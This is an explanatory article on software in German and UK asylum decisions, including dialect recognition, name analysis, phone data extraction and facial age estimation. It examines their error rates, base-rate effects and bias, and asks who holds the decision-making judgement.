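# Automation in asylum decisions: what is delegated to machines and what stays with human caseworkers

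## How an asylum claim is decided

Asylum is the protection a state gives to people who cannot safely return to their own country. A civil servant called a caseworker usually makes the first decision on a claim, after weighing the applicant's account. Over the past decade, asylum authorities have added software to this work. Germany has used programs to help check where applicants come from since 2017, and the United Kingdom has more recently given its caseworkers language models that summarise interviews and search reports on countries of origin. Some observers think officials are handing judgement to machines, while others think people and machines are dividing the work differently and the caseworker still decides what counts as evidence. To assess these views, one has to know the many judgements that an asylum claim involves.

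### Registration, origin and interview

Suppose a man without a passport asks for asylum in Germany, saying that he comes from Iraq and that a militia threatened him over his politics. The police or a state reception facility registers him, and he then lodges his claim with the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), according to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA (2026). New EU asylum rules, which took effect on 12 June 2026 (Zinn, 2026), include a screening of people without papers. It consists of provisional checks of health and vulnerability, an identity check, biometrics and a security check (Informationsverbund Asyl und Migration, *Übersicht GEAS-Reform 2026*, 2026). At this stage, officials want to know who the man is and whether Germany has to deal with his claim. BAMF holds an admissibility interview when he lodges it, according to EUAA's *Information provision*, before anyone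 asks him at length what he fears. In the UK, officials of the Home Office, the interior ministry, usually begin with a screening interview.

A refugee claim concerns danger in a particular country, so the caseworker needs to know where an applicant comes from, even if he has no passport, before assessing that danger. Sometimes nationality nearly decides the case. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that gender and nationality were enough to put Afghan women at risk of persecution. EUAA (2026) records a temporary surge of repeat applications in Germany afterwards.

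Nationality can also count against an applicant. Germany's accelerated border procedure covers people from countries whose citizens rarely receive protection, along with security risks and people who gave false information about their identity, according to Newswav's *Fast-track asylum centre launched at Berlin airport under new EU rules*. The UK keeps a statutory list of "safe" countries, and the Home Office may presume that a claim from one of them is clearly unfounded. Since 3 August 2026 it has also been able to merge the screening and main interviews in some cases. The charity Right to Remain warns in *A major change to asylum interviews from 3 August 2026* (2026) that some people could now be refused without a full interview or a right of appeal. If conditions in a country are temporarily unclear, BAMF may postpone the decision, as AIDA's *Regular procedure* explains. Because nationality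 can affect a claim in these ways, some applicants have a motive to lie about it, and officials have a motive to doubt even truthful answers.

The main interview covers why the applicant left and what would happen if they went back. In Germany, an individual BAMF caseworker conducts it in private. Applicants must attend in person, explain their reasons and hand over any documents they have, according to FIM-Portal's *Applying for asylum*, a government description of the service. BAMF also has a new duty to record the interview under the 2026 reform, EUAA notes. The Home Office's guidance for British caseworkers, *Asylum interviews*, gives the purpose as establishing "as far as possible" whether the claim meets the legal requirements.

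How thoroughly caseworkers can question an applicant depends partly on the time available. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's borders inspector, found that the standard interview slot was two hours and that between 54% and 62% of interviews overran it in the six months to November 2025. Inspectors read files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers. The Home Office replied that the average interview lasted two hours and one minute and that its newer model allows up to three hours. Still, 17.74% of interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 needed a further interview, compared with 2.1% in the inspectorate's 2021 report, when interviews had no time limit.

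### Country information and credibility

The caseworker compares the applicant's account with country information, reports on conditions in the country of origin such as who controls which town, how the police treat government opponents and whether a hospital stocks a drug. The Home Office compiles its own reports for officials, and many authorities keep a research unit that answers questions about individual cases. The wording of a caseworker's question can influence the answer. Caseworkers use the information to check claims about past events, such as whether a militia held a town in a particular year, and to predict what would happen to people like the applicant.

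The caseworker then has to decide whether to believe the applicant. This credibility assessment usually involves checking three things, which Sweeney, in *Credibility, Proof and Refugee Law*, lists as internal consistency, external consistency and plausibility. The caseworker might ask whether the dates the applicant gave at registration match the dates he gave later, whether his story fits the country reports, and whether a man in hiding would have gone to his cousin's wedding. Sweeney objects that the list leaves open how consistent or plausible an account has to be. The wedding question is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because the caseworker can answer it only from their own idea of how frightened people behave.

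British courts have tried to constrain how credibility is judged. The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-004745* (2026), an August judgment in an Afghan man's case, restates the main rules. Caseworkers and judges must assess plausibility in the context of the country concerned and allow for the applicant's age, education and experience of trauma. They may not reject a claim merely because the applicant lied about something, or hold missing evidence against him unless he could reasonably have obtained it. The rule on missing evidence comes from the Court of Appeal's *MAH Egypt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), where the court found that a lower tribunal had in effect required corroboration from an Egyptian applicant, although the law does not require it.

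### The legal test

A caseworker who believes an applicant's account must still decide whether it makes the applicant a refugee. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, as amended in 1967, a refugee is someone who is outside their country because of a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" and who cannot rely on its protection or is too afraid to. The persecution must be based on race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a "particular social group". For the fear to be well-founded, the applicant must be afraid and the risk must be real enough to justify the fear.

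For claims made in the UK since 28 June 2022, the Upper Tribunal breaks this into five questions, which run as follows for the man from Iraq:

1. Does he hold a political opinion, or does the militia think he holds one, that could cause him to fear persecution?
2. Does he in fact fear persecution because of it?
3. Is there a reasonable likelihood that he would suffer persecution for it on return?
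4. Would the Iraqi state fail to protect him?
5. Could he live safely in another part of Iraq?

The caseworker decides questions 1 and 2 on the balance of probabilities, meaning the answer must be more likely yes than no. The later questions use the much lower standard of "reasonable likelihood", and for persecution the Upper Tribunal treats a one-in-ten chance as enough. The same figure appears in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca*, a 1987 US Supreme Court case. A British decision that year set the "reasonable degree of likelihood" test (the Refugee Law Reader's *UNHCR Documents* lists both cases). The British judges set the bar low because of the consequences if an official wrongly expects a person to be safe.

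A low bar for future risk would mean little if caseworkers first discarded every past event they thought less than probable. Suppose the caseworker accepts the man's politics and his fear, but sees only a 40% chance that armed men came looking for him last spring, as he says. If they did, his chance of persecution on return is perhaps 50%, and if they didn't, it is close to zero. His overall risk is therefore about 20% (0.4 × 0.5), twice the threshold. If the caseworker instead disregarded the visit as "not proved", the risk would fall to almost nothing. Courts don't calculate risk this way, but the Upper Tribunal's rule has the same effect. A caseworker may ignore only evidence that deserves no credence at all, and must give everything else "the weight, great or little, due to it".

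An applicant who faces serious harm for a reason outside the Convention's five may still qualify for humanitarian protection, as Right to Remain (2026) explains, and the lower standard of proof then applies throughout. Germany has similar tiers of protection. BAMF considers asylum under the German constitution, refugee status, subsidiary protection and a ban on removal, according to *Short overview of the asylum procedure* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026). However, standards of proof are largely a concept from English-speaking legal systems. The German tradition puts more weight on whether the official is inwardly convinced that the account is true.

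The caseworker's conclusion goes into a written decision. In Germany, a rejection includes an instruction to leave and a warning of deportation. The applicant can appeal to an administrative court and can usually stay in the country during the appeal. If BAMF rejects the claim as manifestly unfounded or inadmissible, the applicant has one week to ask the court to suspend removal. In the UK, a judge of the First-tier Tribunal hears the appeal, and the Upper Tribunal can correct errors of law. The First-tier judge answers question 1 based on the circumstances on the day of the hearing, which may be long after the refusal, so a successful appeal does not necessarily mean that the caseworker made a mistake.

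### Why the answer stays uncertain

Few people fleeing violence gather documents first. In its handbook, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, treats applicants who can document every statement as the exception and recommends giving the benefit of the doubt to accounts that appear credible. *Digital Evidence in Refugee Status Determination* (Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen, 2024) notes that decisions often depend on the applicant's story alone, and reports wide agreement among scholars that refugee law has a "fact-finding crisis". Applicants tell their story through an interpreter, often years after the events, and may find it hard to speak about them. Language tests and X-ray estimates of age are also scientifically uncertain. This shortage of hard evidence largely explains why the dated messages on an applicant's phone appeal to the authorities.

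Asylum decisions also vary with the official who makes them. Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen cite analyses of large sets of rulings in which some judges accepted almost nobody in dozens or even hundreds of cases. Some of this variation may arise because judges hear different kinds of cases, but the researchers who analysed the rulings also identify individual bias.

Hardly anyone finds out whether the decision was right. If the man gets protection, he stays, and people can only guess what would have happened to him in Iraq. If he loses and leaves, the caseworker will probably never hear of him again. Tuckett found that, since a change of computer system, the Home Office had been unable to send even appeal results back to the units that made the decisions. It expected to fix the fault by the end of 2025.

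The Home Office checks samples of its own asylum decisions. By the inspectors' count, reviewers rated 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025; the department's own count was 62%. Another 40% had significant or worse errors but, in the reviewers' view, the correct outcome. The reviewers could judge how well a caseworker had reasoned from the file, but not whether the danger a claimant described, such as a militia waiting for them, was real. Tests of software have a similar limit. An engineer can measure how often a program recognises Iraqi Arabic, but nobody has a list of correct asylum decisions to score a program against.

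### The caseworker's room for judgement

The rules leave a lot to the caseworker's judgment. Caseworkers choose which points to press in the interview and which reports to look up, and they decide whether a vague answer is a sign of trauma or of invention. Training and colleagues influence these choices. BAMF's trainers have given newcomers a checklist from forensic psychology, with items such as unstructured detail and descriptions of one's own feelings, but they concede that no firm rule determines whom to believe. Country guidelines, ready-made paragraphs for decision letters and the habit of looking up how a colleague handled a similar case tend to make decisions more uniform.

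Britain has had trouble training its asylum caseworkers. In Tuckett's survey of caseworkers, 44% said they had received no mentoring. The annual attrition rate was 42.2% between April 2024 and May 2025, and people typically left after about 11 months. Over 80% of respondents found semi-scripted interview guides helpful, though the inspectors saw signs that applicants went unheard when caseworkers followed a script. Almost 84% thought senior managers put the quantity of output first. The caseworkers who receive new software are therefore short of time, and many have little practice at doing the job without it.

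### Where software enters

Asylum tools are part of algorithmic migration management, in which states use automated systems to handle visas, borders and enforcement. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) sorts the systems at EU borders into biometric identity checks, risk assessment, border monitoring, and lie and emotion detectors, which are still being tested. The databases behind these systems hold visa records, fingerprints and alerts about people whom a state wants to return or refuse entry. Some of the systems act without an officer. An airport e-gate, for example, compares a traveller's face with their passport and opens if the two match. Other systems raise a flag, and an officer decides how to respond. An officer holding the passport can check an e-gate's result on the spot, but much of an asylum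 claim can't be checked this way.

The newest British tools use large language models. Engineers train such a model on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, and it writes new text by repeating that prediction one piece at a time. The model can summarise an interview transcript in fluent prose, but the summary can still omit something the applicant said or include something they did not say.

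Suppose BAMF runs a recording of the man from Iraq through a program that estimates dialect, and the result is "Levantine Arabic", the speech of Syria and its neighbours. If the caseworker simply copies that result into the letter as proof of his origin, BAMF has handed the judgement to a machine, which is delegation. If the caseworker instead asks where his mother grew up, hears that she was from Aleppo, and accepts that he is Iraqi, the caseworker has still made the judgement, but the program has changed how. This is reconfiguration, a change in how people and machines share a task without a simple transfer from one to the other. The two versions differ in who holds epistemic authority, the recognised power to say what is known in a case and what counts as evidence for it. The same caseworker signs the letter in both, so the signature can't be used to tell them apart. The law limits how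 far an authority may automate such decisions, and Stephan Scheel has studied how German caseworkers handle such results in practice.

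## Estimating origin and age from names, voices and faces

*Epistemic domination by data extraction* (Scheel, 2024) draws on two days of observation at a Berlin reception centre in late 2019 and on 12 interviews with officials. BAMF had introduced three tools in 2017: a program that writes Arabic names in Latin letters, one that estimates dialect, and one that reads applicants' phones. Every applicant has a name and nearly all can speak, so BAMF can use the first two on people who arrive without papers or a phone. In the preamble to *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a government answer to parliament, Left party MPs put the share of applicants in Germany without recognised identity papers at 49.9% in 2024. Missing papers are a poor guide to whether someone needs protection, since 52.2% of such applicants received it where BAMF decided their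 claims on the merits.

### Names

One Arabic name can have many Latin spellings, such as Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamad. If the police use one spelling and BAMF uses another, one man can be recorded as two people. An applicant from an Arabic-speaking country therefore types his name on an Arabic keyboard at registration, and the software converts it into a standard Latin spelling that officials use from then on. The conversion follows international rules for transcribing modern standard Arabic, according to *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's November 2023 answer to a set of parliamentary questions. Caseworkers told Scheel that they liked this function. Officials delegate the spelling of the name to the software, but the spelling has no bearing on whether the applicant is in danger.

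The program also offers a "name analysis", a list of three or four countries the applicant might come from. The idea is that some names and spellings are more common in some Arabic-speaking countries than in others, and the program draws on a database of about a billion names. The government keeps the method for producing the list secret because it treats the method as the contractor's intellectual property. The caseworkers in Scheel's study said they would never use the list. They considered the spelling of a name a weak sign of origin, with no legal weight.

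BAMF nevertheless ran the analysis 27,385 times in 2022 and 16,654 times in the first half of 2023. In the 2022 cases, caseworkers recorded that the result supported the applicant's stated origin 26% of the time and failed to support it 25% of the time. The other 49% gave no usable or verifiable hint. The 2023 figures were nearly the same (24%, 27% and 49%). So when the program gave a usable hint, it contradicted the stated origin about as often as it supported it, even though the program can list several countries. The dialect software, which BAMF uses on an overlapping group of people, contradicted the stated origin of only about a fifth of them. The two programs can't both be good guides to origin if their results differ this much, and caseworkers who ignore the name list probably lose very little. The figures also show that a count of uses is a bad measure of influence, because BAMF can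 run a program tens of thousands of times without it changing many decisions.

### Two minutes of speech

BAMF used to have language experts check where applicants came from. According to FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, it then introduced dialect recognition software, known as DIAS, to try to replace these checks with automatic analysis of short recordings. At the centre Scheel visited, staff tested people from Arabic-speaking countries who had neither valid identity papers nor an entry in the Visa Information System, the EU's database of visa applications. BAMF has since extended the test to speakers of Dari and Farsi, the varieties of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran.

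The test usually takes place when the applicant lodges the claim, before the main interview. An official explains its purpose and tells the applicant that the result will go into the file. The official then logs in and enters the applicant's file number and personal number, as BAMF's *Tutorial DIAS 3.1* (2022) instructs. The applicant picks up a telephone receiver connected to the computer and talks for two minutes. Most applicants describe their hometown or one of the pictures on the desk.

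The software matches the recording against patterns it learned from other recordings. Most of those recordings came from linguistic institutions that collect speech samples, BAMF (2022) said in reply to an information request. The main supplier is the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*. The software then produces a report listing probabilities for five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and for Dari and Farsi. If the applicant speaks anything else, the report should read "other language" or "other dialect". For the man from Iraq, it might give 70% for Levantine, 20% for Iraqi and small figures for the rest. The official who ran the test can't see the report. Only the caseworker who will decide the claim can open it, through the applicant's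 electronic file, and use it to prepare interview questions.

Coverage has grown slowly. BAMF had added Maghrebi Arabic by July 2022. It also introduced a Pashto model that year, but the Sussex Centre for Migration Research found it unclear whether officials still used it. A Kurdish model had been in preparation for a couple of years. The government's November 2023 list includes neither Pashto nor Kurdish.

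Linguists doubted the software from the start. In IBTimes UK's report on the 2017 launch, *Germany to use speech recognition software to trace origin of refugees*, Monika Schmid of the University of Essex asked how it could tell whether a speaker uses a word out of habit or has just picked it up from an interviewer or interpreter. Having the applicant talk alone into a receiver reduces this problem but doesn't address slower influences on speech. For example, a man who spent four years on building sites in Beirut may have picked up some of the local accent.

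### Why dialects don't stop at borders

One caseworker Scheel interviewed called the dialect results a "rough compass" and gave the example of Daraa, a Syrian town near Jordan. At the time, Syrians received refugee status and people from Jordan did not, because officials considered Jordan safe. The caseworker said drily that everyone claimed to come from Daraa. The software could perhaps establish that such a person spoke Levantine Arabic, but people speak it on both sides of the border, so the result didn't help the caseworker decide which country the person came from.

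More accurate software would not fix this. Even if DIAS recognised every Levantine speaker, a Jordanian who claimed to be from Daraa would pass the test. A true claim could also fail it, as with the Iraqi whose mother came from Aleppo. People learn to speak from their family and neighbours but usually inherit their nationality from a parent, so a person's dialect may not match their nationality.

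How much these mistakes matter depends on which nationalities currently receive protection. BAMF recognised nearly all Syrians as needing protection until it stopped deciding their claims in December 2024. In 2025 it gave protection in only 5.3% of the Syrian cases it decided on the merits, so there was much less to gain from claiming to be Syrian. The rates for Afghans and Iranians that year were 78.9% and 26.8%, so it now matters far more whether the software can tell Dari from Farsi. Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, told AlgorithmWatch that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. Many Afghans have also grown up in Iran as refugees or refugees' children. A young woman from such a family may speak like her classmates in Tehran but still be a citizen of Afghanistan,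 where she would have to live if Germany deported her.

### How often the software is right

BAMF used DIAS about 18,500 times in its first two years, by FIfF's account, and had spent around €2 million on it by July 2018. It ran 29,632 tests in 2022 and another 22,947 in the first half of 2023. The German government put the recognition rate for Arabic dialects at about 80% in 2017 and, after further training, about 87% in 2023. It expected the rate to keep rising.

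These rates come from what the government calls "overall tests". In such tests, engineers normally play the program recordings of known dialects and count how many it labels correctly. The government did not describe the recordings or say who was speaking. When asked about wrong results, it gave one combined figure for the Arabic dialects, which could hide much lower accuracy for one of them, and no figure for Dari or Farsi. It also said there was no "error rate" as such, because the result is only a hint. This answer is weak because a hint can still be wrong, and by the government's own figure the software mislabelled about 13 of every 100 test recordings.

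The government also publishes how often the reports supported what applicants had said about their origin, which was in 78% of cases in 2022 and 81% in the first half of 2023. Staff recorded these figures by hand, and the government warned that they were not very reliable. They measure how often the software agreed with applicants, which is different from accuracy because nobody knows how often the applicants were right. To measure accuracy, BAMF would need to follow up a sample of tested people whose origin it later established by other means, such as a passport. The MPs who asked the questions pointed out that the government had earlier promised a scientific evaluation of some of the tools and that, to their knowledge, none had taken place.

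### When most applicants tell the truth

With a recognition rate of 87%, the share of warnings that are correct can be far lower than 87%, because it also depends on how many applicants are lying.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people take the test, of whom 950 are truthful about where they come from and 50 are not. The tool is right 85% of the time for both groups, and it flags a person when its result doesn't fit their stated origin. It wrongly flags 15% of the 950 truthful people, about 143, and correctly flags 85% of the other 50, about 43. Only 23% of the roughly 185 flags are therefore right. The table repeats the calculation with the official rates.

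| Share of speakers the tool gets right | Truthful people flagged | Untruthful people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (official rate, 2017) | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 85% (illustration) | 143 | 43 | 23% |
| 87% (official rate, 2023) | 124 | 44 | 26% |

Even at the latest rate, about three out of four flagged people are telling the truth. The tool would have to be right 95% of the time for half of its flags to be correct. A flag raises the chance that the person is untruthful from 5% to 26%, which justifies asking more questions about the hometown but is far too weak to justify refusing a claim.

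The assumption that 5% of applicants are untruthful may be wrong, and it can be roughly checked against official figures. In the first half of 2023, 19% of reports didn't support the applicant. If the software made errors 13% of the time in real use, about 8% of applicants would have to be untruthful to produce that many flags, and about 37% of the flags would be right. BAMF ran 22,947 tests in those six months, which would mean some 4,400 flags, roughly 2,700 of them against truthful people. This estimate assumes that the software works as well on a nervous applicant speaking into a telephone receiver as it did in BAMF's tests, and if it works less well, more of the flags are false.

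The calculation also leaves out the border problem, because it treats every false claim as involving the wrong dialect group. A tool would never flag the Jordanian who claims to be from Daraa, and it could flag the Afghan woman from Tehran even if it recognised her speech correctly. Both cases make a flag less useful than it appears from the table.

Officials can easily trust a percentage too much. Westerling (2022), in *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum*, argues that people interpret digital evidence, including voice biometrics, with a shared and mostly unspoken overconfidence, and that this can raise the burden of proof on applicants. An applicant whose result is flagged has to explain the percentage as well as tell a believable story. Verfassungsblog (2026) adds that people often describe DIAS as neutral and objective, although those it affects have trouble getting the information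 they need to challenge it. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, found the agency's digital tools expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful. The caseworkers in Scheel's study were also sceptical, which offers some protection against overconfidence. However, they were a small group at one centre in Berlin in the tool's early years, and their scepticism doesn't protect applicants whose caseworkers elsewhere take the percentage at face value.

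### The linguist's report

If serious doubts about an applicant's nationality remain after the interview, BAMF can order a separate report from a linguist. It does this only in exceptional cases, and the German government keeps no count of them.

A linguist can work in much finer detail than a program with seven categories, listening for sounds, words and endings that distinguish one district from the next. The linguist then explains which of them led to the conclusion. A judge can examine that reasoning and ask about the linguist's training, and the applicant's lawyer can ask another linguist to listen to the same recording. A DIAS report gives the lawyer a figure such as 70%, with no explanation of how the software reached it.

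Linguists make mistakes too, and courts have had to decide how far to trust them. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court considered reports by Sprakab, a Swedish language-analysis company, in two cases about people who said they were from Somalia. It allowed tribunals to rely on such reports but left the judge in each case to decide how much weight to give them. It also criticised analysts for going beyond language to assess how much the applicants knew about the country, without having shown they were qualified to do so.

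Evidence about dialect can decide a case. In August, *Iraqi loses 13-year UK asylum bid* (Tahir, 2026) reported on a man who said he was a Syrian Kurd. The court found that his Kurdish dialect showed he came from Iraq, almost certainly from the area around Duhok. Duhok is in the north-west, not far from Syria, and people on both sides of the border speak varieties of Kurmanji, the most widely spoken form of Kurdish. The court needed evidence that distinguished between areas where the same language is spoken. The label "Kurmanji" alone would have been useless, as "Levantine" is for Daraa. Speech can at most show where a person learned to talk, and a judge still has to decide what that implies about his nationality.

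### Estimating age from a face

Officials may also have to decide whether young people who arrive alone are children, who go into the care of a local authority. Mistakes in either direction are serious. A child mistaken for an adult may have to share accommodation with strangers, and an adult mistaken for a child could end up in a school or children's home.

The UK plans to use facial age estimation in these cases. Engineers train a program on a huge number of photographs of people whose ages are known. The program then converts a new photograph into numbers and estimates an age from them within seconds. Unlike facial recognition, it does not try to identify the person. The Home Office chose it over X-rays and MRI scans, partly because it is faster and cheaper. In July 2025 the minister responsible told the UK Parliament that the government could fully integrate it into age assessments during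 2026, subject to further testing, but the schedule has since slipped. According to *Facial age estimation*, a guide the Home Office published on 29 May 2026, officials do not yet use the technology in real cases. Testing was to continue throughout 2026, with use at the border planned for 2027.

The department has already bought facial age estimation technology. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reported that a three-year, £322,000 contract began on 1 June 2026, with Akhter Computers as the main contractor and the German company Cognitec supplying the biometrics.

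#### How large the errors are

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimate and the person's true age. The Home Office guide relies on tests by NIST, the US standards agency, on about 11 million official photographs. On visa photos, the best program's average error has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 since NIST began its tests in 2014. For people aged 16 to 18, even the top systems have an error of about 2.5 years.

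An average error of 2.5 years means that some estimates are off by much more. If errors fell in a bell curve around the true age, about a quarter of 16-year-olds would be estimated to be 18 or older. Actual results can be worse, because the programs tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's data on the program that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The program put more than a third of 16-year-olds at over 18 when it was given good photographs from an immigration office, and more than two thirds when it was given hurried webcam pictures taken at the US border.

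The border pictures are probably closer to what British officers will have. Lighthouse Reports also obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025. Officials had tested seven programs on 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence permit photographs. About 500 of the people had been photographed at their first encounter with officials, and these pictures were "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. The officials suspected that trauma and hard journeys make people look older, but they couldn't separate this effect from the effect of poor picture quality.

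The errors also affect some groups more than others. In the leaked report, the best program on average estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it averaged 4.6 years, enough for a 14-year-old to be classed as an adult. People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group in age disputes in 2025. The NIST data show a similar pattern for Cognitec's program, which classed more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults across four sets of photographs, but fewer than a quarter of Eastern Europeans of the same age, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. Cognitec replied that such bias affects all the programs NIST tests and that its own program's bias is low for its level of accuracy.

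One remedy is a "challenge age" above 18, like the one shops use when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. With a challenge age of 22, the program would class as adults only people it estimated to be older than 22. Fewer children would be treated as adults, but more adults would be treated as children. A higher threshold can also widen the relative gap between groups. At a threshold of 18, 16-year-old West Africans were more than twice as likely as Eastern Europeans of the same age to be misclassified by Cognitec's program, and at 24 they were more than ten times as likely. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the errors from 50 in 100 to 10 for one group and from 23 to 1 for the other. Fewer children in both groups are then misclassified, but almost all of the remaining errors are in the first group.

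#### How officers do without it

Officers' own judgements of age are unreliable. Of the 1,885 people they assessed as adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. A tool that helped officers avoid some of these mistakes would be useful.

This 17% is the share of "adults" who were really children, while the program's error of more than a third is the share of 16-year-olds it took for adults. As with the dialect flags, one can't be converted into the other without knowing how many children and adults are in the group. Officers also give people the benefit of the doubt, whereas the program's figure uses a strict cut-off at 18. The two figures therefore don't show that officers do better. A fair trial would have officers and the program judge the same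 disputed cases, with the same benefit of the doubt, and compare both with the results of full assessments.

#### Who makes the finding

Under the Home Office plan, an immigration officer who doubts a person's claimed age would consider the estimate alongside the person's appearance and behaviour, then make the initial decision. If the officer is satisfied from the start that the person is a child, there is no scan. If someone without documents claims to be a child, officials may treat them as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person looks and behaves as if they are "significantly over 18". In all other doubtful cases, the person goes to a local authority as a child. Social workers then carry out any full age assessment, for the local authority or for the Home Office's National Age Assessment Board, as Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement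 facial age estimation technology at border* explains.

Although the program officially decides nothing and social workers make the full finding, a person whom two officers judge to be clearly an adult may never reach a social worker. For that person, the officers' initial decision matters most, and that is the decision in which the estimate is used. The two officers' judgements must also be independent, and they would be less so if both officers saw the same estimate before making up their minds. Officers could avoid this by writing down their own views before looking at the estimate, which would fit the Home Office's stated aim of letting them "test their judgement" against it.

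The timing also differs from that of the German dialect test. A BAMF caseworker reads the dialect report before a long interview in which the applicant can explain a mismatch. At the British border, officers may be working under pressure with people who have just got off a small boat. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) calls this stage the "gatekeeping of child protection".

Critics disagree about whether safeguards would be enough. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the government to scrap the plan. The British Association of Social Workers has warned of "major safeguarding mistakes". A coalition of refugee and children's organisations, whose report EIN covered in June, sees new risks for children unless the government adds robust safeguards. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests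 and trials independently. The campaign group Foxglove says in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) that the Home Office has refused to publish its impact assessments. Those assessments and the trial results would help outsiders judge whether the estimates improve on what two officers can see.

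## Reading applicants' phones

A dialect test can't show whether an applicant comes from Daraa or from a Jordanian town across the border, but photographs taken in Daraa and stored on the applicant's phone might. BAMF's third tool extracts such data from applicants' phones. An Act of 20 July 2017 gave BAMF this power, according to a data protection complaint by GFF (2021), a German civil rights organisation that has supported a lawsuit against the practice.

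While the power was still a proposal, supporters argued in a paper to a Bundestag committee that phone data can quickly help officials check whether applicants' statements about their identity and nationality are plausible. The results would also help the official who conducts the interview. The supporters said officials would use the tool only on people without a valid passport or passport substitute, and the software would analyse stored data without tracking how anyone used their phone.

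### Who has to hand over a phone

Under BAMF's internal instruction *Auslesen mobiler Datenträger* (2024), staff demand the phone and its password from anyone who can't show a valid passport, a substitute travel document or other suitable identification. A state-issued identity card, driving licence or military pass with a photograph is usually enough, but a student card or a tazkira, an Afghan identity document, is not. The rule on tazkiras can affect many people with good claims, since Afghans made up 58,889 of the 87,394 people who received protection from BAMF in 2025, according to the Bundesregierung.

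If a document looks forged, staff treat the applicant as having none. They don't read the phones of applicants from six Western Balkan countries, and BAMF doesn't send those applicants' documents for forensic examination either. Applicants of any age can have their phones read, but an unaccompanied child must first have a guardian and a valid asylum claim. People lack papers for many reasons, according to GFF's *Invading Refugees' Phones* (2019). Some lose a passport on the way or have it taken by traffickers, and others come from countries where few people have one.

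At the Berlin centre that Scheel visited, police searched people who had neither papers nor an entry in the EU's visa database. If they found a phone, they asked its owner to sign a consent form and unlock the phone. The form was misleading because the law requires applicants to cooperate and BAMF could extract the data against their will. Most people agreed after hearing that refusing might count against them.

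Under the 2024 instruction, staff don't need the applicant's agreement to read a phone. They tick one of four boxes on a form: the applicant hands over a phone, has none, has left it elsewhere or refuses. An applicant who hands one over signs after getting it back, so the signature can't be consent to the reading. Staff may not take a phone by force, but they warn anyone who refuses that BAMF will close the case or, after examining the claim, reject it.

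### From the phone to the file

Suppose the man from Iraq hands over his phone and password when he registers. An official first checks the central register of foreigners and the visa database. If another German authority has already confirmed that his passport is genuine, he gets the phone back unread. Otherwise the official connects it by cable to a kiosk, a computer that extracts the data while he waits in the room. He is not allowed to see the screen. Staff in Berlin told Scheel that extraction took between five minutes and several hours.

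The kiosk collects the country codes of the applicant's contacts, calls and text messages, the length of the calls and the languages of the messages. It also collects the country endings of websites he has visited and location data from photos and apps. The software summarizes this data in a report that also gives the make of the phone and the date it was first used. Tables and pie charts show, for example, the five countries with which he exchanged the most calls and messages, and pins on a map show where the stored photographs were taken.

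The caseworker can't tell from a pie chart whether 200 calls to Turkey went to a brother, an employer or a smuggler. BAMF says it focuses on metadata, such as the time and country of a call. But Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), a Berlin law firm representing an applicant in a complaint about phone reading, points out that the law doesn't rule out evaluating the messages themselves.

The finished report goes into a protected "data safe". To see it, the caseworker has to apply to a BAMF lawyer who is qualified to be a judge. The lawyer has to consider whether BAMF could establish the man's origin in a less intrusive way. If the lawyer releases the report, it goes into the asylum file and the caseworker uses it to prepare the interview. BAMF later sends a copy to the local immigration office with its decision on the claim.

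### How often a reading helps

According to figures the government gave the Bundestag in 2021, cited by Scheel, about a third of the phones from which BAMF successfully extracted data produced meaningful results. About 30% supported the applicant's stated origin, and only about 2% refuted it. Scheel doesn't state the base for these last two figures, but they add up to about a third, so it is probably the same. The share of usable results then fell. In the first half of 2023, 73.2% of evaluations produced none, according to Jentsch Rechtsanwälte, which puts the share of contradictions over the years at 2% to 3%.

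However, BAMF reads many phones without releasing the resulting reports to caseworkers. In 2019 it read 10,116 devices belonging to first-time applicants, but caseworkers applied for the results only about 4,600 times, according to *Geflüchtete klagen gegen das Auslesen ihrer Handys* (Biselli, 2020). If the 2% refers to released reports, about 92 of those 4,600 would have refuted an applicant's stated origin, or roughly one for every hundred phones BAMF read.

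Phone readings could still be useful with a refutation rate of 2%. If 5% of applicants lied about their origin, as in the dialect example, a tool that correctly refuted 2% of all claims would detect two in five of the false ones. But the figure fits badly with the idea that deception is widespread. Either few applicants lie about where they come from, or the readings miss most of those who do. In both cases, BAMF searches the phones of many truthful people for each false claim it finds.

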